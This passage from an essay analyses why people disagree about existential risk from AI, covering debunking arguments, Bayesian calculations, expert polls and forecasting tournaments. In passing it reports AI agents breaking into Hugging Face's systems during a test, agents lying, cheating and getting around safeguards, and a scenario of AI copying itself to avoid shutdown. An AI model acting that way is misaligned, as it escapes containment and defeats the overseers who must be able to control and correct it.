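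Sceptics of AI risk also persuade their friends. In *Pinker on alignment and intelligence*, Hanania writes that his views on AI shifted after conversations with Pinker and the economist Robin Hanson. He already knew both men personally and calls them two of the smartest "anti-doomers" alive. Their arguments may well have been good, but a newcomer who became worried about AI after talking to two friends in the AI safety community would be a standard example of social influence.

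Alexander and Pinker may agree on more than they admit. In the satirical commentary *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Robbins (2026) points out that both think AI is dangerous and should be regulated but not banned. Much of their remaining disagreement is about probabilities, which Pinker dismisses as "moods with decimal points".

### Doubts that need no psychological explanation

Some sceptics do not deny that AI is powerful, so Pinker's failed predictions do not count against them. The entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan told Mounk, in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, that he would put extinction by AI in the same category as an alien landing. He thinks we may already have something like human-level AI, so neither Turing's account of dismissal as wounded superiority nor Russell's account of it as denial fits him well. But Kaplan attributes fear of AI to decades of science fiction,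 which is the same kind of psychological explanation that sceptics object to when others apply it to them.

The Korea Times editorial makes its case without appealing to psychology. It cites several expert reports to show that there is no consensus behind the extinction scenarios, and it attributes recent incidents with runaway AI agents to poor oversight and engineering flaws, which it says companies can fix with known security practices. Both points are relevant, but the lack of consensus doesn't mean experts agree that extinction is unlikely. And if a leading AI company makes elementary mistakes with today's systems, there is little reassurance that it will handle stronger ones well.

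The most developed position of this kind is in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and distinguish between inventing new methods, building products with them, and using those products. They argue that methods can improve quickly while adoption takes decades, because organisations, laws and habits change slowly, especially where mistakes could kill someone. In their view, this gives society time to respond.

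Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. They argue that a clever system can do great harm only if people give it access to important things, and they expect companies to withhold that access until the system has proved reliable in less important work. In the meantime, people can monitor AI, audit it and limit its permissions, as they already do with other software. Because they might be wrong, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make society more resilient whatever happens, such as better defences against cyberattacks.

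Narayanan and Kapoor had already published a book against exaggerated claims for AI, so they have some professional interest in AI turning out to be ordinary. But people who know nothing about them can check every step of their argument. The weakest step is probably the assumption that slow adoption gives protection. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, before any customer had adopted them, so slow adoption by hospitals and banks made no difference. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that better containment would have stopped the agents, and that companies now have a strong reason to build it. Whether containment can keep up as the agents improve depends on engineering and on how companies behave under competition.

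## What an argument from motives can establish

Both sides of the dispute over AI risk explain their opponents' views by money, friendship, pride or fear. Suppose one of these explanations is right, and a group of experts would have held its view whatever the facts were. Concluding that the view is therefore false would be the genetic fallacy, which means judging a claim by its origins and ignoring the reasons for it. Jong and Visala, in *Evolutionary debunking arguments against theism, reconsidered*, describe the fallacy as confusing the context in which people discover an idea with the context in which they justify it. But origins can matter. Most people would stop trusting a weather forecast if they learned that the forecaster had rolled dice. A debunking argument tries to use a belief's origins to cast doubt on it without committing the fallacy.

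### The argument in premises

Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out its structure:

- *Causal premise.* Some process explains why a person believes a claim.
- *Epistemic premise.* That process is "off track", meaning that it does not lead people towards the truth.
- *Conclusion.* The person's belief is unjustified.

Critics usually offer less than is needed to establish the causal premise. Every belief has some causes that have nothing to do with its truth. Kahane points out that Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, which is no reason to doubt relativity. The off-track process has to explain the belief so fully that nothing that would lead to the truth also contributed to it. A student who first hears about AI risk from a friend at dinner has a social cause for her belief, but the dinner may only have introduced her to arguments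 that she then judged on their merits.

People can also adopt a view for a bad reason and later find good reasons to keep it. Kahane mentions a speculation that Karl Marx's ideas about alienation grew out of a painful skin disease. Even if they did, Marx may have later found good reasons for them, which a critic would still have to answer.

Kahane calls debunking arguments "purely negative", because showing that someone has no justification for believing a claim does not justify believing the opposite. To show that the belief is probably false, a critic would need to show that it came from a process that tends to lead people to false beliefs. Jong and Visala consider this possibility for religious belief.

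Debunking weakens a belief most when the belief rests on intuition alone, because no other reasons support it. Kahane borrows an example from the philosopher Tim Mulgan. Philosophers generally agree that Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives people whatever pleasant experiences they like, refutes the view that only pleasure matters. Mulgan notes that many undergraduates are unconvinced, and that few of these students become philosophers. The consensus may therefore be partly a selection effect. In the dispute over AI risk, a probability that someone reports as a gut feeling is likewise much more vulnerable to debunking than an argument that other people can check.

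### The argument in numbers

Bayes' theorem shows how much a successful debunking argument takes away. Suppose that an outsider gives a claim a probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, before she learns that a community of experts accepts it. If the community would agree with probability 0.9 were the claim true and 0.6 were it false, her new odds are

$$\frac{1}{9} \times \frac{0.9}{0.6} = \frac{1}{6}$$

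which is a probability of about 14%. Other invented numbers for the community give other results:

| The community | Chance it agrees if the claim is true | Chance it agrees if the claim is false | Outsider ends at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds somewhat to the facts | 0.9 | 0.6 | 14% |
| Would agree whatever the facts were | 0.9 | 0.9 | 10% |
| Has an even chance of being either of these | 0.9 | 0.75 | 12% |
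| Is drawn towards falsehoods | 0.6 | 0.9 | 7% |

An outsider might give a claim a 10% chance of being true, then raise that to 14% when she learns that the expert community agrees on it. If a critic proves that the community would have agreed whether or not the claim was true, her estimate returns to 10%. If she thinks his explanation has an even chance of being right, it ends up near 12%. It falls below 10% only if the community accepts falsehoods more readily than truths.

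The outsider still has to judge the direct arguments. If she finds them strong enough to multiply her odds by 4, they raise her probability from 10% to 31%, even if the community's agreement is no evidence. Motives can affect this step too. A one-sided community may have looked harder for arguments on its own side, as Nuño Sempere complained about AI risk, and the outsider can't check arguments that nobody looked for.

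A critic can question the weight of experts' agreement without showing that they copy each other blindly. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, offers a proof that his test for whether a second expert's agreement adds evidence also applies to partial followers. Someone who follows the first expert only 40% of the time still adds nothing if he would follow her just as often when she is wrong. His agreement is informative if he had some chance of catching her mistakes. He might have run his own experiment, or thought of objections to her reasons that she had missed and answered them. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that the proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. If a follower is good at choosing whom to follow, his choice is evidence about the person he chose. This is consistent with Goldman's principle, because such a follower is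 more likely to agree with someone who is right and so does not meet Goldman's condition.

### Telling the same story in reverse

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that motive explanations of views on AI risk are too easy to vary. If one person says that experts benefit from playing up the danger, another can say that AI developers benefit from playing it down, since they would rather be famous for wonderful technology than for endangering everybody. The same kind of explanation can be given for views on nuclear war or climate change. The commenter accepted that motivated reasoning exists and might play some role, but wanted further evidence.

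Pointing out that the other side may also have a motive is a good reply to anyone who offers only a possible motive, but it does not show that opposite explanations are always equally good. In the 1950s, a critic could have said that cancer researchers had an interest in frightening smokers, because alarm brings grants, and that cigarette companies had an interest in reassuring them. Both explanations appeal to self-interest, but the companies' internal documents support the second.

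Both explanations can also be right because, as Kahane notes, debunking arguments can apply to both sides of a dispute. Suppose a second community rejects the claim in the numerical example, and had a 0.6 probability of rejecting it if it were true and 0.9 if it were false. If the two communities reach their views independently, this rejection cancels the first community's agreement, and an outsider who hears from both stays at 10%. She falls to 7% if she debunks only the believers and rises to 14% if she debunks only the sceptics. If she debunks both, she returns to her prior of 10%, which need not be 50%, and has to rely on the arguments. Someone who examines only his opponents' motives can therefore move towards the conclusion he prefers without making a mistake at any step.

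Some philosophers appeal to evolution to discredit particular moral intuitions. Kahane argues that this reasoning, if it works at all, undermines far more of our values than they intended. Similarly, a critic who dismisses every belief that people learned from friends and colleagues with a common funder would have to dismiss much of science.

### What makes a motive explanation testable

A motive explanation can be tested when it specifies a mechanism, a predicted pattern and a comparison group without the motive. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs that meets these conditions. The mechanism was sponsorship, the predicted pattern was a shortage of unfavourable conclusions in reports sponsored by drug companies, and the comparison group was reports sponsored by non-profit organisations. Of the non-profit reports, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5%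 of the company-sponsored ones. Equal percentages would have counted against the explanation. Neither this study nor the Cochrane review of sponsored research establishes how sponsorship affected the conclusions.

Goldman thinks a bias shared by a whole field is harder for outsiders to detect than a single expert's financial interest. One reason is that nobody in the field can serve as a comparison. For example, if competition for funds leads researchers to habitually overstate how much their evidence proves, an outsider who asks their colleagues will hear the same overstatement.

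A motive explanation also has to account for a disagreement better than other explanations do. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, describes one alternative in an October 2025 interview, *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan is ‘use AI to make AI safe’*. In her experience, people's views of the danger from AI correlate closely with how much they expect it to boost research and technology. If that expectation accounts for most of the disagreement, motives may explain little of it.

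One could test this by comparing people who expect the same speed-up but have different stakes, such as AI company employees with and without shares. If the shareholders worried less, that would support the motive explanation. If they worried just as much, the result would be harder to interpret, because owning shares might have changed how much of a speed-up they expect. Borjas and Breznau raised the same problem about controlling for research design. Surveying people both before and after they received their shares would be more informative.

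### Herd's estimate of bias on all sides

Seth Herd worked on a US government research programme about bias in intelligence analysis before turning to AI alignment in 2022. In 2026 he argued that confirmation bias, partly due to motivated reasoning, makes people on every side of the AI debate too confident. He does not say who is wrong. Motives could make people look forward to a bright future, but they could also attach them to a theory, a group or an image of themselves as willing to face doom.

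Herd expects bias to matter more in this debate than in most because experts get so little feedback. In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had started from opposed views of expert intuition, agreed that it can be trusted only when the subject has stable regularities and experts get plenty of practice with quick, clear feedback. Chess and firefighting meet these conditions, but stock-picking and long-range political forecasting do not. Goldman suggests that an expert's track record may be the best evidence a layperson has. Few people can judge a prediction of an eclipse over Santa Fe in April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to check it, which won't be possible with a forecast of human extinction.

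According to Herd, bias can enter when people frame a question, when they select, evaluate and remember evidence, and when they decide which experts to trust. He expresses each bias as a Bayes factor, the number by which it multiplies a person's odds. He includes framing, selection, evaluation and memory twice, once for the person's own bias and once for the bias of the people they rely on. In the table, the number before each slash is the person's own bias.

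| | Very careful thinker | Careful only in selecting evidence | Typical study participant | Motivated person in an echo chamber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 1.05 / 1.05 | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.5 / 1.5 |
| Selecting evidence | 1.1 / 1.1 | 1.1 / 1.1 | 1.9 / 2 | 2.5 / 4 |
| Evaluating evidence | 1.06 / 1.06 | 1.12 / 1.12 | 1.12 / 1.12 | 1.4 / 1.4 |
| Remembering evidence | 1.02 / 1.02 | 1.1 / 1.1 | 1.1 / 1.1 | 1.2 / 1.2 |
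| All eight multiplied | 1.55 | 2.86 | 9.01 | 63.50 |
| Reduced because biases can conflict | 1.39 | 2.30 | 6.60 | 44.70 |
| Where a fair 50% ends up (rounded down) | 58% | 69% | 86% | 97% |

On these figures, two typical people with opposite biases could start from evidence that justifies 50% confidence and end up at about 87% and 13%. Herd calls the individual numbers little better than order-of-magnitude guesses, but he stands by the claim that biases compound. He found no usable evidence on framing, and mostly assumed that social biases are about as large as individual ones.

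Multiplying the factors is right if each bias distorts a different part of the reasoning and all of them favour the same side. To see what happens when they do not all favour the same side, write $b_i$ for the separate factors and $\rho$ for the correlation between their directions. The typical size of the total bias $B$, in either direction, is then

$$|\ln B| = \sqrt{\sum_i (\ln b_i)^2 + \rho \sum_{i \neq j} \ln b_i \,\ln b_j}$$

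For the typical participant, $\rho = 1$ gives Herd's 9.0. If the directions are independent ($\rho = 0$), the biases partly cancel and the total is about 2.8, enough to move a fair 50% to 73% or 27%. Herd guessed a correlation of 0.7 and so kept 70% of the amount by which the product exceeds 1. This crude shortcut gives 6.6, close to the 6.8 from the formula.

The biases also overlap. In a 2006 experiment by Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, people judged political arguments and then wrote down their thoughts. When the argument was unwelcome, the most committed participants mostly listed criticisms of it. Recalling these criticisms was part of evaluating the argument, so adding a separate factor for memory probably counts some of the same bias twice.

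Converting laboratory results into Bayes factors is more doubtful than multiplying the factors. A 2009 review found that the odds of choosing to read congenial material were about 1.9 times the odds of choosing uncongenial material, and Herd uses 1.9 as the Bayes factor. But the effect on a reader's beliefs also depends on how persuasive each article is. For someone who reads 13 articles in favour of a claim and 7 against, the six extra articles multiply her odds by only 1.13 if each changes them by 2%, but by 3 if each changes them by 20%. Specialists also tend to know the main arguments on both sides already, and Herd describes the importance of selection for them as uncertain. Without the two selection factors, the typical participant's total falls from 9 to 2.4. Biases plausibly accumulate over a long chain of reasoning, but the evidence for any particular total is weak.

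### Carlsmith's and Soares's framings

Herd illustrates framing with two analyses from 2022. Joe Carlsmith divided an AI catastrophe into six steps that would all have to happen, multiplied their probabilities and got about 5%, which he later raised to 10%. Nate Soares listed conditions that would all have to hold for things to go well, thought each unlikely, and put the chance of catastrophe above 90%.

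Framing alone can produce a gap this large. Someone who gives a 60% chance to each of six steps required for disaster gets a 5% chance of disaster, while someone who gives a 60% chance to each of six conditions required for survival gets a 5% chance of survival, and so a 95% chance of disaster. A habit of saying "60%" about anything uncertain can therefore lead to opposite conclusions, depending on which outcome a person divides into steps. Steven Pinker likewise assumes that disaster is the outcome that requires many things to happen when he objects to long chains of dubious assumptions.

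People can check their own estimates by trying both framings. Someone who gets 5% for disaster and 5% for survival has contradicted herself, because the two have to add up to 100%. At least one of her twelve numbers must be wrong, and looking for it is more useful than asking which framing she finds natural. Herd reports that he can make both framings agree with his own estimate, but only with some work.

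The contrast does not show that either Carlsmith or Soares was biased. Each may have chosen his framing because of what he already thought would happen if nobody took special precautions. Facts about his psychology cannot settle whether he was right, because that depends on AI.

### Whether a consensus can form in time

If individual judgement is this unreliable, one response is to wait for evidence strong enough to convince people whatever their motives and priors. In a 2026 essay in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defends this standard and describes its drawbacks. She compares science to a court, which excludes rumours about the defendant and the impression that he looks shifty, although a perfect reasoner would give both some weight. Scientists likewise rely on preregistration, reproducibility and peer review because they cannot easily verify one another's honesty.

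Such norms are valuable because they can produce evidence that outweighs differences in priors. Suppose one reader gives a claim a 1% probability and another gives it 50%. Evidence that multiplies the odds by 10 moves them to 9% and 91%, and evidence that multiplies the odds by 1,000 moves them to 91% and 99.9%. Even if both readers then had a bias against the claim as large as the one Herd attributes to a typical person, they would still think it more likely true than false, at about 60% and 99%.

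The drawback is that careful norms can delay agreement on a true claim for a lifetime. In 1896, the Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius estimated how much the planet would warm from carbon dioxide released by human activity. Cotra puts the scientific consensus about eighty years later, and the UN's climate panel published its first report in 1990. Arrhenius's case shows that such a delay is possible, although it was chosen in hindsight, like those of Wegener and Marshall.

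Cotra thinks these norms have a serious chance of getting people killed in the case of AI, because the technology changes faster than researchers can study it. In 2025 METR published a randomised trial in which AI tools seemed to make programmers slightly slower. When her colleagues tried to study newer tools, the design failed because participants left or changed which tasks they worked on. They were afraid of having to do their normal work without AI.

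Cotra would still keep the scientific norms. She strongly disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the danger, but has some sympathy with their argument that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. She expects that governments with looser scientific standards would more often produce vaccine bans than sensible AI rules. Cotra used to advise Coefficient Giving, so a critic could easily claim she has a motive for wanting strict rules soon. Her defence of the norms is more credible because it goes against that motive.

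Cotra's hope that scientists will agree in time fits the motive better and deserves a closer look. She points out that people used to argue over whether anyone would build AI agents or connect them to the internet, and that these questions are now settled. Researchers have seen thousands of public examples of agents lying, cheating and getting around safeguards. She expects rapid progress in AI to quickly produce enough evidence for a consensus that could justify serious technical standards.

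Experts could plausibly come to agree about how AI systems behave, because researchers can test those claims repeatedly. Agreement about extinction is less plausible, because researchers would have to extrapolate from weaker systems, and people with different priors already draw opposite lessons from the same incidents. But technical standards may not need that agreement. A government can require companies to contain agents that break into other firms' computers without first deciding whether such agents could kill everyone.

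## Surveys and forecasting studies of the disagreement over AI risk

The social explanations of the dispute over AI risk predict who should be worried. If the concern comes mainly from the AI safety community, other AI researchers should worry little. If people dismiss the risk mainly because they don't know the arguments or find them unpleasant, they should worry more after studying the arguments. There is now some evidence on both predictions, because pollsters have asked thousands of AI researchers about the risk and forecasting researchers have paid small groups to argue about it for weeks.

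### Polls of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a small research group with close ties to the AI safety community, runs the largest polls. Its *FAQ* lists rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, all led by Katja Grace. The 2023 round is usually called *Thousands of AI Authors*, after the paper that reports it, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). AI Impacts invited people to that round because they had published at one of six leading AI venues, not because of their interest in safety, and 2,778 answered.

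The answers depended a good deal on the wording. Across versions of the question, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanently and severely disempower humanity. IFLScience reports these figures and adds that only 38% gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 10% chance when asked how good or bad advanced AI would be overall. The median estimate was therefore below 10% for some wordings and at least 10% for others.

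Questions about timing produced an even larger gap. In the 2023 round, researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When AI Impacts asked about every occupation instead of every task, the 50% date was 2116. Machines that can do every task can do every job, so the second date should not be 69 years later. Many of these numbers are probably rough impressions rather than settled beliefs.

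AI Impacts polled researchers again in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. According to *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, 1,489 people answered the question about extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, with a median of 10% and a mean of 18%. The median has doubled from 5% in 2023, but this may overstate the rise in concern because people tend to answer in round numbers. If 41% of respondents say 10% or more and the rest say 5% or less, the median jumps from 5% to 10% once another 9% of respondents raise their answer from 5% to 10%.

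About a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2024 replied. At least half of those who answered the extinction question put the probability at 10% or more. If researchers with that view were twice as likely to reply as the others, their share of everyone contacted would be about a third, and if they were half as likely, it would be about two-thirds. Grace argues in her FAQ that critics underestimate how robust the method is, partly because an earlier description was too brief. She may be right, but a fuller description would not show what the people who didn't reply think.

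Even after a large correction, many AI researchers outside the safety community take the risk seriously, which counts against the strongest version of the claim that recruitment into AI safety produces the concern. A weaker version fits the data better. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers from the AI safety and existential-risk communities gave a median probability of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Selection could explain a higher estimate inside the community, but so could people finding good reasons to worry when they study the question closely.

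The opposite charge, that AI researchers play down the danger to protect their pay and pride, is also poorly supported. People whose careers depend on AI have a reason to call it safe, yet half of those who answered in 2024 put the risk at 10% or more. They answered 21 months before Jacob Coxon resigned, which gives some support to Zvi Mowshowitz's view that the public warnings of autumn 2026 came largely from people who had been worried for some time.

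However, a poll cannot show where people got their numbers. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 AI models from 33 developers the same question. He warns that their answers are not independent judgements, because the models probably repeat their training data, which includes published polls of experts. Treating the answers as 241 new opinions would count some researchers twice. Human respondents may also have repeated a number they had read, though presumably less often.

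Other samples are less representative. Palisade Research, a non-profit, filmed interviews with 22 people and has published 12, all with current or former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of human extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at at least 10%, which he considers absurdly high. Palisade says it approached people through its own contacts and members of safety teams are overrepresented. But Nanda's minimum matches the median in the 2024 poll, so at least his answer is not unusual.

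Some polls that sound alarming are about something much milder than extinction. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks to have more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. But a loss of more than $100 billion could count as catastrophic, and Hurricane Katrina cost more than that. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. A researcher could favour that out of concern about unemployment or cyberattacks, without expecting anyone to die.

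### Whether sceptics know the arguments

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked experts how well they knew the ideas behind concerns about AI risk. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 answered.

The respondents' beliefs fell into two clusters. In one, people saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that people overstate the catastrophic risks. In the other, people saw advanced AI as an agent that would develop drives towards self-preservation and control. The clusters were not separate camps, though. In the whole sample, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% must have agreed with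 both.

People who knew less about AI safety were less worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others. Field concludes that some scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

The link between familiarity with AI safety and concern about AI risk could come from learning, if the arguments are good and people who read them become worried. Selection could also explain it, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. Socialisation could too, since people who join the community pick up its opinions along with its vocabulary. A single survey cannot separate these explanations, because they all predict the same link.

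The correlation was also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that people overstate the risks, which means that it accounted for about 5% of the variation. A few safety researchers may have produced most of that. They made up 9.3% of the sample, most of them came from the Cambridge fellowship that also funded the survey, and their average scores fit a group of only seven people. If a share $p$ of the sample differs from everyone else by $\Delta x$ in familiarity and $\Delta y$ in opinion, and nothing else links the two, the correlation is

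$$r = \frac{p(1-p)\,\Delta x\,\Delta y}{\sigma_x \sigma_y}$$

where $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ are the standard deviations in the whole sample. On Field's five-point scale, the safety researchers agreed that the risks are overstated about 1.7 points less than the rest. Suppose that they also rated their familiarity 2.4 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 4, and that ratings within each group had a standard deviation of 1.2. The correlation would then be about −0.19 even if familiarity made no difference to anyone else. Repeating the analysis without the safety researchers would show whether this is what happened.

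The paper's abstract is wrong that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence. According to the paper's table, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, so the other 37% knew at least a little about it. The 21% figure is the share who said they knew it well or fairly well.

Field also tested whether reading changes people's minds. He randomly assigned participants one of four short texts, including a passage by Stuart Russell on the dangers of AI and a news article that did not mention extinction. Their views shifted slightly towards concern, but not by a statistically significant amount. One might have expected a larger change if sceptics only needed to hear the arguments, but the reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people continued past it, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

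The most worried participants were slightly less familiar with standard machine-learning concepts. A sceptic could therefore reverse Field's conclusion and say that people worry because they don't know how AI works, but that explanation has the same weaknesses as Field's.

### The persuasion tournament

People who answer a poll gain nothing by thinking hard about it. In 2022 the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute tried to change that with a tournament for 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored competitions. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how they went through four stages over four months. The institute rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

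By the end, the median AI expert and the median superforecaster were still far apart:

| By 2100, because of AI | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (at least a tenth of humanity dies within five years) | 12% | 2.13% |
| Human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

The AI experts and the superforecasters did not persuade each other much. Months of discussion with sceptical outsiders should have calmed the experts if they had been worried only because they talked mainly to each other. The same discussions should have made the superforecasters more worried if they had been calm only because they hadn't heard the arguments.

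The experts also gave higher estimates than the superforecasters for every other cause of extinction, including nuclear war and engineered diseases, though the gap was much larger for AI. Selection may therefore explain some of the gap, since people who expect disasters are more likely to make a career of studying them. The experts included researchers from think tanks that work on threats to humanity and AI researchers from leading laboratories.

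Critics doubted that the tournament was a fair test. Scott Alexander thought that many participants had never heard the arguments about AI before, and that they could not absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Another participant, Damien Laird, said that team discussions faded as the tournament went on. The incentives were also limited, because prizes could not reward anyone for correctly predicting human extinction.

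### Eight weeks of organised disagreement

The institute answered some of these criticisms with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree do research together using a procedure both sides accept in advance. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. They published the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) and in a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

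The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either human extinction or a collapse of the human population or economy to a tiny fraction of today's size for at least a million years.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
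| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI beats humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| AI causes severe harm within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Persuasion did not account for most of the small change in estimates. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six credited how governments and the public had reacted to GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released. Among the sceptics, the median rose slightly while the mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

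Ignorance is unlikely to explain the sceptics' resistance. They read a series of essays on AI risk by Holden Karnofsky and other material recommended by Open Philanthropy staff, and most attended question sessions with specialists. Participants also had private calls every two weeks with someone from the other side and had to summarise that person's views. At the end, each side could list the other's best arguments well.

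The sceptics were as confident as the concerned participants that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. They therefore don't fit Turing's explanation, that people like to believe humans are superior, or Russell's account of researchers who retreat into saying that human-level AI will never come.

But the institute had chosen people who were unlikely to change their minds. The sceptics' forecasts had stayed below 1% throughout the tournament, so they had already heard at least some of the arguments and not been persuaded. Many of the concerned participants were recommended by Open Philanthropy, which also funded the project and was unlikely to nominate people who were wavering. The study therefore provides little evidence about how a typical AI researcher would respond to eight weeks of argument.

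### What would change their minds

Participants looked for events by 2030 that would change their estimates, and came up with about 250 ideas. The researchers turned the best ones into forecasting questions. For each, participants gave the probability of the event and their estimate of existential catastrophe if it happened. The researchers then calculated the estimate that each person should hold if it did not happen, using the rule

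$$P(U) = P(C)\,P(U \mid C) + (1 - P(C))\,P(U \mid \text{not } C)$$

where $U$ is the catastrophe and $C$ is the event. For example, someone who starts at 25%, thinks that an event is 20% likely and would drop to 6.2% if it happened has to rise to 29.7% if it doesn't. The table gives the median answers to five of the questions:

| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event, sceptics / concerned | Sceptics' estimate if it happens / if not | Concerned estimate if it happens / if not |
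|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 1% / 25% | 1.0% / 0.10% | 25% / 23% |
| Superforecasters change their views on AI risk | 5% / 30% | 1.0% / 0.02% | 28% / 17% |
| Respected alignment researchers change theirs | 3% / 20% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 6% / 32% |
| Major powers go to war | 2% / 11.5% | 0.20% / 0.12% | 40% / 19% |
| AI solves new problems in mathematics | 20% / 10% | 0.12% / 0.10% | 20% / 24% |

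Learning the answer to the question about METR was expected to narrow the disagreement most, but only by about 5%, from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant. The researchers did not ask what would happen if several of these events occurred together, so the percentages for single questions cannot simply be added.

Arithmetic explains part of this stubbornness. A sceptic at 0.1% cannot consistently think she has more than a 10% chance of ending up above 1%, since that possibility alone would put her estimate above 0.1%. Expecting only small changes is therefore not a sign of a closed mind. The sceptics' median would have risen tenfold if testers had found the dangerous abilities that METR looks for. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 was the kind of real-world demonstration that sceptics said they found more persuasive than theory,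 though it was not the same event. It would be useful to ask the same 22 people for new estimates.

The answers were also unstable. One question asked about two AI disasters in a row, the second deadlier than the first. After about an hour's thought, the concerned participants' median forecast was 17% if this happened and 23% if it did not. In ten-minute forecasts on a similar question, their medians had been 37% and 23%.

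Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the remaining disagreement to longer-term expectations and general views of the world, but they don't put a percentage on either. The two sides nearly agreed when the question covered the next thousand years, though that question also counted milder outcomes, such as a halving of the population or very low well-being. The longer period probably mattered more than the milder outcomes, because when the researchers kept the 2100 deadline and asked about the death of 60% of humanity, the estimates were still 1% and 32%.

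The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants pointed out that the arrival of humans drove many large mammals to extinction, and they gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. These differences could come from different priors. Given Little's result about priors and motives, watching the two groups respond to the same evidence would probably not reveal whether motives had shaped those priors.

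Both groups also cared a lot about what their peers thought. Of the questions that would be settled by 2030, the most informative for sceptics was whether superforecasters would change their views, and for the concerned group it was whether respected alignment researchers would. The sceptics' median forecast was 50 times higher if their peers changed their minds than if they did not. On this evidence, the sceptics defer to a few respected people much as critics often accuse the AI safety community of doing.

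Rosenberg and colleagues think it is mostly reasonable for people to be influenced when others change their minds. Careful people who change their minds have probably learned something important. But a group whose members all wait for each other may respond slowly to new evidence.

### Who was right about AI progress

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the results with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI, and the superforecasters had done so by more. The table shows the probability that each group had given to what actually happened:

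| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts expected too little of AI, which counts against the idea that they exaggerate what it can do to attract money or attention. It also fits the complaint that outsiders are too sceptical about AI. But the experts did worse on the same tournament's questions about green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, while the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, the experts by more.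 Experts in both areas seem to have expected faster change than outsiders did, which was a better guess for AI than for hydrogen. Selection could explain this, because people who think a technology will matter are more likely to specialise in it.

Across all 38 questions, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups were much more accurate than educated members of the public, but no more accurate than a simple forecast that nothing would change.

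Getting AI progress right is also different from getting extinction right. Treat the four AI results as a single event, fast progress, to which the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% and the experts 24.6%. Even if someone thought that AI could cause extinction only after fast progress, learning of it could raise her estimate to at most

$$P(\text{extinction} \mid \text{fast}) \le \frac{P(\text{extinction})}{P(\text{fast})}$$

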